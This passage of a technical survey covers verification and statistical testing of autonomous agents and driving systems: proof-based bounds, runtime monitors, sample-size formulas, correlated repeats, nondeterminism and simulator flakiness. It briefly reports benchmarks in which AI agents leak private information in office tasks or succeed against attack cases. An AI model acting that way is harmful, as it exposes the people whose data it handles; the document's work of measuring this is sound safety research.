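This allows for the worst case, in which perception and the brakes never fail in the same run. After eight hours, the bound for perception was 95.59%. With a bound of 99% for the brakes, the bound for the whole car is 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1 = 94.59%. The perception and brake bounds each have 99.9% confidence. If the evidence for them is independent, both are correct with 99.8% confidence (0.999²).

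The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind and must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor. It must also move closer to either surface when it is too far from that surface. Proofs, together with assumed guarantees about the drone's sensors and flight, cover the 53% of situations with good satellite reception and moderate wind.

| Analysis after 8 hours | Simulated runs | Of these, failed | Situations passed by proof | Lower bound |
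| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake, without sensor guarantees | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 91.55% |
| Brake, with sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 94.59% |
| Drone, whole system simulated | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone, with guarantees | 1,738 | 0 | 1,980 | 99.81% |

The brake figures leave out runs that the tool rejected. With the sensor guarantees, 15 minutes of testing gave a better bound for the brake than eight hours without them. For the drone, four hours gave a bound of 99.64%, which was also better than the bound from eight hours of simulating the whole system.

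These are lower bounds, not estimates of how often the system is safe. The 197 failures in the brake example were inaccurate distance readings, and many of them may not have brought the car too close to anything. The assumption about the brakes also limits the bound to at most 99%, however long the tests run. The 91.55% baseline uses the same contracts and brake assumption, so the comparison measures what the sensor guarantees add, not the benefit of splitting the car into components.

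The assumptions matter as much as the percentages. If a sensor maker's guarantee is wrong, the tool counts untested situations as safe. The brake proof also assumes that the car ahead never slows down faster than the car under test can, which excludes the case where the car ahead hits a wall. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

Writing the proofs may be getting easier. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the brake by hand, which took a long time. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which the researchers consider about as complex, in a few minutes. This requires little trust in the AI, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks the proofs. So far, however, Lean can handle only simple components, with arithmetic but no loops.

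### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system affects its environment, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model.

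The basic objection is that the guarantee covers only the model. Ferrando and colleagues, who use formal verification themselves, write that any model of the real world is incomplete, and that the guarantee no longer holds when the environment falls outside the model. Accurate predictions do not ensure safety either. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning, execution and later updates, and lead to unsafe decisions.

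A second objection is mathematical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases can be arbitrarily complex. The paper measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some safe systems will always lack a certificate, but a developer who needs one can choose a design simple enough to verify.

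The best answer to the first objection is that a model can be useful without being complete or predicting what will happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says the model must cover the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, should allow more behavior than is really possible. In the stove example, nobody has to predict when the user will pick up the phone, because the model can let the stove come on at any minute. If the robot keeps the rule in every case, no real user's timing can make it break the rule.

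But a model that allows too much can make a proof impossible. Ferrando and colleagues changed their cruise-control program so that the driver could always override it. The property they wanted to prove was then false in the model that allowed every combination of facts, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. They could prove it only by assuming that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe, which real drivers sometimes do. How far guaranteed safety scales therefore depends on whether there are models that include what really happens and in which a useful rule still holds.

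Such models are easier to find for software than for households. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann says that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but expects AI to change this. AI can search for a proof or certificate while a small, trusted program checks it. Trust in the result then depends mainly on the specification and the assumptions, which people have to examine.

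Ammann directs the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work on certificates showing that a controller, combined with a world model, meets its specification. Ammann's document sets out plans through 2027 but reports no verified system from the programme, so the strongest evidence that the approach works at scale still comes from conventional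 software.

### Checking the model while the agent runs

The main proposal of Ferrando and colleagues' 2021 paper is to use a monitor to check whether the environment still matches the model that a proof depends on. A developer writes the assumptions once, in a simple language, and a compiler turns them into both the environment model for AJPF and a monitor for real runs.

The researchers tested this on the cruise control that the driver can override. In a motorway simulator, they caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, which the proof had assumed drivers never do. The monitor reported the broken assumption at the moment they accelerated. It took about half a millisecond per event on average, and this did not increase with the length of the run.

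The alarm means that the proof no longer applies, not that the agent has broken a safety rule. It is most useful if it comes early enough for a backup system to act. If the stove proof assumes that nobody turns the stove on while the robot is out, a monitor would report the user's phone command at once, ten minutes before the rule could be broken. Ammann's programme also includes plans to check observations against the mathematical model during operation.

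A monitor of this kind reads the same processed facts as the agent, so if a faulty sensor reports that it is safe to accelerate, neither detects the danger. Probabilities are also harder to check than yes-or-no assumptions, because no single run can refute them.

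## Estimating how often the agent breaks the rule

Calculating the probability of a violation from a Markov chain requires a chain that fits the agent, and no such chain is available for most agents. Statistical model checking instead estimates the probability from simulations. The tester runs the agent many times in a simulator, checks each run with a monitor and counts the violations. Each run includes randomness from the agent, the environment and the simulator, so the estimated rate describes the three combined.

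### A claim that counting can test

Counting cannot show that "the robot is safe", but it can test this claim:

> In dinners drawn from this scenario distribution, the probability that the robot breaks the stove rule is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

The claim applies to a single dinner, and only to dinners that the scenario generates. If users call the robot away from a quarter of simulated dinners but half of real ones, the robot could break the rule about twice as often as estimated.

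The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that the robot is safe. If the true probability were 1% or more, a result this good would come up at most 5% of the time.

The tester also has to decide which runs count. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested agents on 12 office tasks for the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore. One kind of criterion required that an email not reveal somebody's health information. An agent that never sent the email would pass without being tested, so they marked the criterion "not applicable", left it out of the safety score, and tracked how often this happened.

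### How many runs it takes

The natural estimate of the violation probability is the share of runs that break the rule. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent runs that is always enough for a chosen accuracy:

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and α is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Halving ε requires four times as many runs.

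This formula works for any true probability, but it is a poor fit for rare violations. An error of one percentage point is no use if the rate is about 0.1%. If the agent never breaks the rule in testing, a simpler calculation does better. With a violation probability of p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

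| Result | Upper bound on the violation probability (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| No violations in 300 runs | 1.0% |
| 1 violation in 300 runs | 1.6% |
| 3 violations in 300 runs | 2.6% |
| No violations in 3 million runs | 1 in a million |

If a run takes a minute, 300 runs take five hours on one computer and three million take almost six years. A thousand computers would finish the three million runs in about two days, but few teams can afford that for every new version of an agent.

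### Looking at the results early

Testers usually stop when the results look good rather than after a fixed number of runs, which makes ordinary confidence levels wrong.

Suppose a team wants to show that an agent keeps a rule in more than 80% of runs, but the true rate is exactly 80%. A test that requires the first 14 runs to be clean will wrongly pass the agent 4.4% of the time. Tests that allow one violation in 22 runs, or two in 30, also wrongly pass it less than 5% of the time. But if the team checks at 14, 22 and 30 runs and stops at the first pass, the chance of a wrong pass is 8.6%, and additional checks raise it further.

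A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One version keeps a score that starts at 1. Each safe run multiplies the score by 1.125, each violation multiplies it by 0.5, and the agent passes if the score reaches 20. For an agent that is safe exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. An agent with no violations passes after 26 runs, and one violation along the way raises that to 33.

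In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this kind of score on 8,000 simulated series of 500 runs, all with a true rate of 80%. Across six choices of multipliers, at most 4.71% of the series passed wrongly.

The paper also compares 18,445 runs under Hoeffding's formula with about 300 for a sequential test. The 18,445 runs are enough to estimate any rate to within a percentage point, while the sequential test only decides whether the rate is above a threshold. The paper's formula for the sequential test gives about 300 runs if the threshold is 99% and the agent never fails, but about 7,500 if the threshold is 85% and the true rate is 86%.

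A pass is also permanent. Bhardwaj and colleagues fed 340 failures in a row to a test that had already returned a pass, and the result did not change. This is mathematically correct, because the guarantee limits the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 by mistake. But a pass is evidence only that the agent was better than 80% at some point. After any change to the agent, the score should start again at 1.

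### Repeated runs of one scenario

The bounds above assume independent runs. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each. If the robot forgets the stove when the doorbell rings in one run, it will probably forget it again when that scenario is repeated, so the repeat adds less information than a new scenario would.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the uncertainty into two parts. With N scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the average result is

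(σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N

where σ_b² measures how much the violation probability differs between scenarios, and μ_w measures how much the result varies between runs of the same scenario. Extra repeats reduce only the second part. The correlation between two runs of the same scenario is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

The correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario is 0 when all scenarios are equally dangerous and 1 when each scenario either always passes or always fails. Treating the runs as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per scenario. With R = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 55 independent ones.

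If all 300 runs are clean, the upper bound therefore rises from 1% to roughly 5%. However, ρ cannot be estimated from 300 identical results. Using only one run per scenario gives a bound that holds for any ρ, and with 30 clean runs that bound is 9.5%. By the same calculation, 12 scenarios like those of Baek and colleagues could not bring the bound below 22%, no matter how many times each was repeated, even if they were a random sample of office work.

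Zhou and colleagues measured ρ for language models solving programming problems. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts, and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs with one prompt as independent made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. In each run, the model wrote a single answer at a low-randomness setting, so an agent that acts over many steps may well have a lower ρ.

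Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting this correlation alongside an agent's accuracy. A high value means that the agent behaves consistently, which is desirable only if its behavior is safe.

### New scenarios or more repeats

If new scenarios are free, the best use of a fixed number of runs is one run per scenario. A Scenic program comes close to this, since it can generate a new scene for every run. Scenarios that people write and check by hand are expensive, and then repeats make sense. The best number of repeats, according to a formula from Zhou and colleagues rewritten in terms of ρ, is

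√( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new scenario / cost of a run )

If a scenario costs as much as 25 runs, this gives five runs per scenario when ρ = 0.5 and about three when ρ = 0.75. The exact number matters little, because precision changes slowly near the optimum. On the programming problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

Measuring ρ requires at least two runs per scenario, and Zhou and colleagues found two or three sufficient. More repeats are useful if the list of scenarios is fixed, for example because a regulator has chosen it. Differences between scenarios then no longer count as uncertainty, and repeats are the only way to improve the estimate. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested Sonnet 5.5 three times on each of 26 engineering tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% confidence interval for its average score was 0.305 to 0.326.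 This interval does not include uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks.

Repeated runs also help compare agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates what share of the variation in single-run scores reflects real differences between agent configurations, and how many runs must be averaged to raise that share to 80%. If the share is 50% for a single run, averaging four runs raises it to 80%.

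### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

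This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

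The server returns the same answers when given exactly the same batch, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so the results look random to them. When Thinking Machines Lab used code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for serving models has begun to adopt such code, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described the problem as a practical one in November 2026.

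Removing the rounding differences would make the model repeatable, but not the whole agent. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace variation through the other parts of an agent, including retrieved documents, retries, timeouts and tool results. Fixing the random seed makes token sampling repeatable, but a web page the agent reads can still change between runs. To replay a run exactly, a tester must also record what the tools returned and feed it back to the agent.

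Testing at temperature zero has another drawback if users will run the agent at a different temperature, because the agent may break the rule more or less often there. In one experiment below, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero.

### How much agents vary in practice

That experiment comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. The study tested three models with two agent programs at two temperatures, and repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each combination. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature zero. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these early differences led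 to different solutions.

We can use their figures to estimate ρ. With the agent program R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If every task were equally hard, the standard deviation would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. The observed variance is about half what equal difficulty would produce, which suggests a ρ of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because it comes from ten scores.

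Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs than scores on a whole benchmark. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes three runs of one model on one task with very different scores, including a zero. It attributes such differences to early choices, such as which application to open first. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated 60 attack cases three times and found that the overall success rate of the attacks was fairly stable. In 27 of 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks changed by at most one, but a change of one is large because the categories average only two cases each.

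For safety, variation between attempts at the same task matters even if the average is stable. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) gave agents 110 harmless office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. In one, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the reason out of a calendar that the whole company can read. Each agent tried each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. DeepSeek was safe in at least one attempt on 51.8% of tasks and Gemini on 46.4%, so their order reverses on this measure.

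None of these percentages is the probability of a violation in a single run. An agent with a 5% chance of a violation on every task would be safe in all five attempts on only 77% of tasks. The tasks are also unusually difficult, because the researchers began with requests on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs and then had models write variations. Agents probably break the rule less often in ordinary office work. Some error also comes from the judge, a language model that agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 90% of a sample of runs.

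### Violations too rare to wait for

Suppose the truck ahead brakes hard in one run out of 1,000, and the car then breaks the gap rule one time in ten. The violation probability is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs will probably contain no violation.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common and then corrects for the change. If the tester makes the truck brake hard in half of all runs, each of those runs gets the weight

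0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

because hard braking is now 500 times as common as it should be. In 1,000 runs, about 500 contain hard braking and about 50 of those break the rule. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 500,000 runs to match that.

The method fails if the altered scenario makes another way of breaking the rule too rare. Suppose a second car cuts in too closely in one ordinary run out of 500, and that this always causes a violation and never happens in the same run as hard braking. The true probability of a violation is then 0.0021. If the altered scenario makes cut-ins as rare as 1 in 100,000, each one gets a weight of 200. About 99% of experiments with 1,000 runs contain no cut-in and give an estimate near 0.0001, which is 21 times too low. The other 1% give about 0.2,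 which is 95 times too high. These errors cancel out on average, but not for a tester who does the experiment once. The low estimate also looks precise because it is based on 50 violations.

Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original scenario keeps every weight at or below 10, but it doesn't guarantee that a cut-in will appear.

Splitting is an alternative that doesn't change the scenario's probabilities. The tester saves the simulator's state whenever the gap falls below 10 m, restarts many runs from those states with new random draws, and repeats this at 5 m. If 10% of runs reach 10 m, 5% of those reach 5 m, and 2% of those fall below 2 m, the probability of falling below 2 m is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, again 1 in 10,000. Splitting works badly if only a few runs reach the first stage, because all later runs then descend from the same few situations. It also needs intermediate stages, and a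 rule such as "no refund before a policy check" has no obvious ones.

### Long scenarios from short ones

Long routes take a long time to simulate, and many share the same parts. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulate four short scenarios separately: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They then calculate the probability that a car keeps a rule on a route made of these parts.

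Multiplying the pass rates would be wrong, because the rule may depend on what happened earlier. One of their rules forbids more than one near-stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes no near-stop on the straight road with probability 0.7, one with probability 0.2, and more with probability 0.1. At the intersection, it makes none with probability 0.6 and at most one with probability 0.9. A car that arrives with no near-stops may make one, but a car that has already made one may not. The probability of keeping the rule is therefore

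0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.75

while multiplying the two pass rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The method passes the monitor's state from one part to the next in this way.

The car's state when it arrives also affects the estimate. If cars reach the intersection at higher speeds than they had at the start of the separate intersection runs, those runs are not representative. The researchers correct for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to runs whose starting states resemble those of actual arrivals.

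*Specifying and Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Agents Across Simulators* tests seven composite routes with four rules, for 28 route-rule pairs, using the simulator MetaDrive and its built-in driving policy. The method used 1,000 traces per short scenario, and direct simulation used 1,000 per route. The two estimates differed by 0.039 on average, and by less than 0.05 in 20 of the 28 pairs. Some of the difference is due to chance, since an estimate from 1,000 direct runs is accurate only to about 0.03.

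The largest error was 0.116, where direct simulation gave a probability of 0.310 and the composed estimate was 0.426. The rule required the car to steer sharply for three steps in a row at some point, on a route with a straight road followed by the other three parts in random order. The researchers attribute the error to poor overlap. On the full route, the car starts each part in the state it reached at the end of the previous one, and too few of the separate runs had started in similar states. The cut-in example has the same weakness, and more varied starting speeds and directions reduce it.

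For the two rules that forbid something, the estimates also tended to overstate safety. On routes with a fixed order, the composed probability of keeping the rule was higher than the direct one in nine of ten cases.

The method saves time mainly by reusing traces. With 15 minutes for each estimate, it collected 14.6 times as many traces as direct simulation, and its results were closer to those from the larger experiment (0.029 away on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation). When the total computing time was equal, the advantage disappeared. These distances compare each method with its own earlier result, so they don't measure any lasting bias.

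The calculation treats each run as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. This is reasonable for a simple driving policy, but a language-model agent's state includes all the text so far, so two runs would rarely reach the same state.

### Agents whose failures are related

Some systems combine several agents, for example one that drafts a refund and another that reviews it. To say what each agent must do, Bhardwaj and colleagues write contracts with hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session if two statements hold whenever the session starts in a permitted state:

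- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard constraint.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets drops below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.2, k = 3 and five soft constraints, the agent may break one constraint indefinitely because it still meets 80% of them. If it breaks two, it has three steps to recover. The definition is weak enough that an agent can satisfy it while repeatedly breaking two soft constraints for three steps and recovering for one. Since each statement may fail 1% of the time, both are guaranteed to hold together only 98% of the time.

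Agents are often combined by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 18,000 tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, in which one agent passed its work to another. Ordinary code judged the results, so no language model could introduce errors that the agents shared. The first agent was always mistral-small-24b, and the researchers varied the second.

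| Second agent | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either failed | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different company | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that one agent fails when the other fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the other does not. It measures dependence better than the percentage here, because the second model from the same company was weaker and often failed alone, which lowers the percentage. Using a different model clearly reduced the dependence, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference.

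With two copies of the same model, the first agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. A second copy would therefore be almost useless as a backup. But the dependence helps if the system needs both agents to succeed, because both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, whereas independence would give 38.1%.

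Some of the second agent's failures may come from the first agent's bad output. But a similar pattern appeared in smaller experiments where the agents worked separately, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The models were small and failed often, so the exact figures are a poor guide to stronger agents. In a run of 1,901 tasks with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Grok failed on only 33, and the second agent also failed on all 33.

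A worst-case bound like the one in ScenicProver holds even if the agents' failures aren't independent, but it is often useless. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the lower bound on how often all four succeed is 0%. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence can be worse, because the resulting bound can be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose failures matched such a model for every pair but not for all three together. A lower bound meant to be correct 95% of the time was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% with 2,000, because more data tightened the bound around the wrong value.

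The paper's own method records how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together, then finds the lowest success rate the whole system could have given those records. For four agents on 717 tasks, this lower bound was 24.6% using pairs and 41.2% with triples added. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Counting these joint successes directly gives a lower bound of about 50%, so a team that can run the whole system should do so and use the indirect method only for systems it can only test in parts.

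## When repeated runs, simulators and the real world disagree

Suppose a car breaks the gap rule in one simulator and follows it in another. The simulators may model braking differently, but the car's behavior may also vary from run to run in both. If it breaks the rule in 30% of runs in each simulator, running the test once in each will give opposite results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A tester should therefore repeat the test in one simulator first, then compare violation rates between simulators, and only then compare simulation with the real world.

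### Why the same test gives different results

A simulator can produce different traces from run to run even when the scenario, the random seeds and the agent's software stay fixed. One reason is scheduling, because the operating system may run the simulator's parallel tasks in a different order each time. If this changes the order in which numbers are added, the computer may round the result differently. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone doesn't make runs differ, since the same sums in the same order always give the same error.

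The physics can also vary. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which advance the world in small time steps. Games often use the duration of the last frame as the next step, so a busy computer takes longer steps. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, and a simple engine moves it in each step at the speed it had when the step began. The exact stopping distance is 25 m, but the engine computes 25.5 m with 0.05-second steps and 26 m with 0.1-second steps. If a parked truck is 27.8 m ahead, the car stops 2.3 m from it with the shorter steps and 1.8 m with the longer ones, so the same driving passes the gap rule on an idle computer and fails it on a busy one. A fixed time step removes this source of variation.

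The third cause is the timing of messages. Driving software usually consists of separate programs that send each other data. In Apollo, one program predicts how other road users will move, and another, the planner, chooses the car's path. The planner starts at regular intervals and uses the newest message of each kind, so if a prediction arrives a millisecond late, the planner uses an old one. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but that its input varies between runs. In 4 of 20 runs of one scenario, the car cut off a vehicle waiting at a traffic light and hit it.

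### How often verdicts change

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA 0.9.6, now an old version. They left out the driving software and made cars and pedestrians follow fixed paths at a T-junction. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times and reported the largest standard deviation in position at any moment. They set 1 cm as the acceptable limit.

With pedestrians alone, the variation was far below a millimetre. It reached 3 cm when two cars passed each other, 31 cm when they collided, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. In the pedestrian collision, the position of a second, uninvolved car also began to vary about five seconds later. The variation stayed under 1 cm only when the researchers ignored everything after a collision and kept the load on the processor and graphics card at or below 75%.

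Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were almost identical and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who repeats a test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

Later studies included real driving software. The verdict changes that Amini and colleagues found, in 1% to 74% of tests, depend heavily on the combination of simulator, driving software and rule. The table shows the share of tests that both passed and failed at least once in ten runs:

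| Simulator and driving software | Stay in lane | Keep away from vehicles | Keep away from fixed objects | Reach the destination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |

Within CARLA, the share of tests that change verdict on the lane rule ranges from 1% to 40% depending on the driving software, so a measurement made with one agent is weak evidence about another. The share also depends on the situation. Only 1% of tests changed verdict when BeamNG's built-in driver had a single-lane road to itself.

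In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.15, and the outcome varied in 96 of them (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, it varied in three of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving software and different scenarios, so the simulators may not explain the whole difference. The 43.6% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table above because Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changed. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others therefore counts as flaky, even though the car fails every time.

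In CARLA, the traces from repeated runs diverged in every scenario. In 217 of the 220, they diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. After 12 seconds, the average similarity between two traces was below 10%. The measure multiplies the similarities of all the observations and actions up to that point, so even small differences can produce a low score. For example, 480 values that are each 99.5% alike give a product of 9%. Despite these differences, more than half of the scenarios had the same outcome in all ten runs.

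### What to do with a flaky test

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests, the kind some testers discard as simulator glitches. Only one was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning round. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving that turned out differently from run to run. Discarding all 40 would have thrown away many possible failures of the driving software.

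A simulator's collision reports can be wrong. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, which may explain some of the variation they saw. A monitor that computes distances from logged positions, as in the shared adapters described earlier, does not depend on that detector.

They recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs will reveal the flakiest tests but can miss others, since a test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. To save reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's results will vary. The classifiers' F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 82% to 96% on three of their setups.

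A developer who wants to fix an intermittent failure must first reproduce it. Huai and colleagues record the messages between Apollo's programs during a full simulation, work out which ones the planner used for each decision, and run the planner alone on those messages. Of the 6,158 scenarios they examined, 187 had collisions in some runs but not others. Their replays detected 658 collision failures reliably and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. Because other vehicles cannot react in a replay, it can show that a repaired planner now chooses a different path, but checking whether that path is safe requires a new simulation.

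Another approach is to remove parts of the test, using the statistical criterion mentioned earlier to decide whether the shorter version still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* tried this on three systems with different sources of randomness:

- a lift system whose control program uses random search
- a wheeled robot, where the variation comes mainly from the simulator and from message delays
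- a robot arm whose neural network turns random noise into movements.

Checking every removal with many runs would take too long. The faster versions of the method therefore accept removals provisionally, save intermediate versions of the test, and return to a saved one if a later statistical check fails.

The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because a long test gives random events more chances to prevent the failure. Suppose a household robot forgets the stove when the doorbell rings during cooking, but random delays earlier in the evening often mean that dinner is over before the bell rings. If the test starts just before the doorbell, while dinner is still cooking, the robot might forget the stove in 80% of runs instead of 20%. The short test is better for finding the bug, but its 80% failure rate doesn't measure how often the robot forgets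 the stove on an ordinary evening.

### Comparing simulators

If violation rates from repeated runs differ greatly between simulators, the difference has a cause other than random variation between runs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives an example of a lane-keeping system tested on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the simulator Udacity but drove out of it in Donkey and BeamNG.

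The paper's search method, MultiSim, looks for failures that hold in more than one simulator. It runs every candidate road in two simulators and scores how far the car strays in each and how much the two results differ. It then varies the roads that score badly in both. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems on pairs of the three simulators. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found held across simulators, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and merges the results, reached 65%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using a second simulator, and the rest from consulting it during the search.

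Simulators that differ in their level of detail may disagree far more. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The simple simulator gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and uses simplified physics. For the two driving systems tested, the simulators agreed on 78.5% and 62.3% of scenarios. But the simple simulator found only 11.3% of one system's failures in the detailed simulator and 25.4% of the other's.

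High agreement is easy to get when failures are rare. For the scenarios with 78.5% agreement, the published percentages imply roughly this split per 1,000:

| | Detailed simulator: failure | Detailed simulator: pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple simulator: failure | 17 | 165 |
| Simple simulator: pass | 50 | 768 |

The two simulators agreed on 785 of the 1,000 scenarios, barely more than the 775 or so expected if they had reported failures at the rates in the table but independently of each other. A program that always answered "pass" would agree with the detailed simulator on 933 and find no failures. For the scenarios with 62.3% agreement, independent verdicts would agree more often, about 67% of the time.

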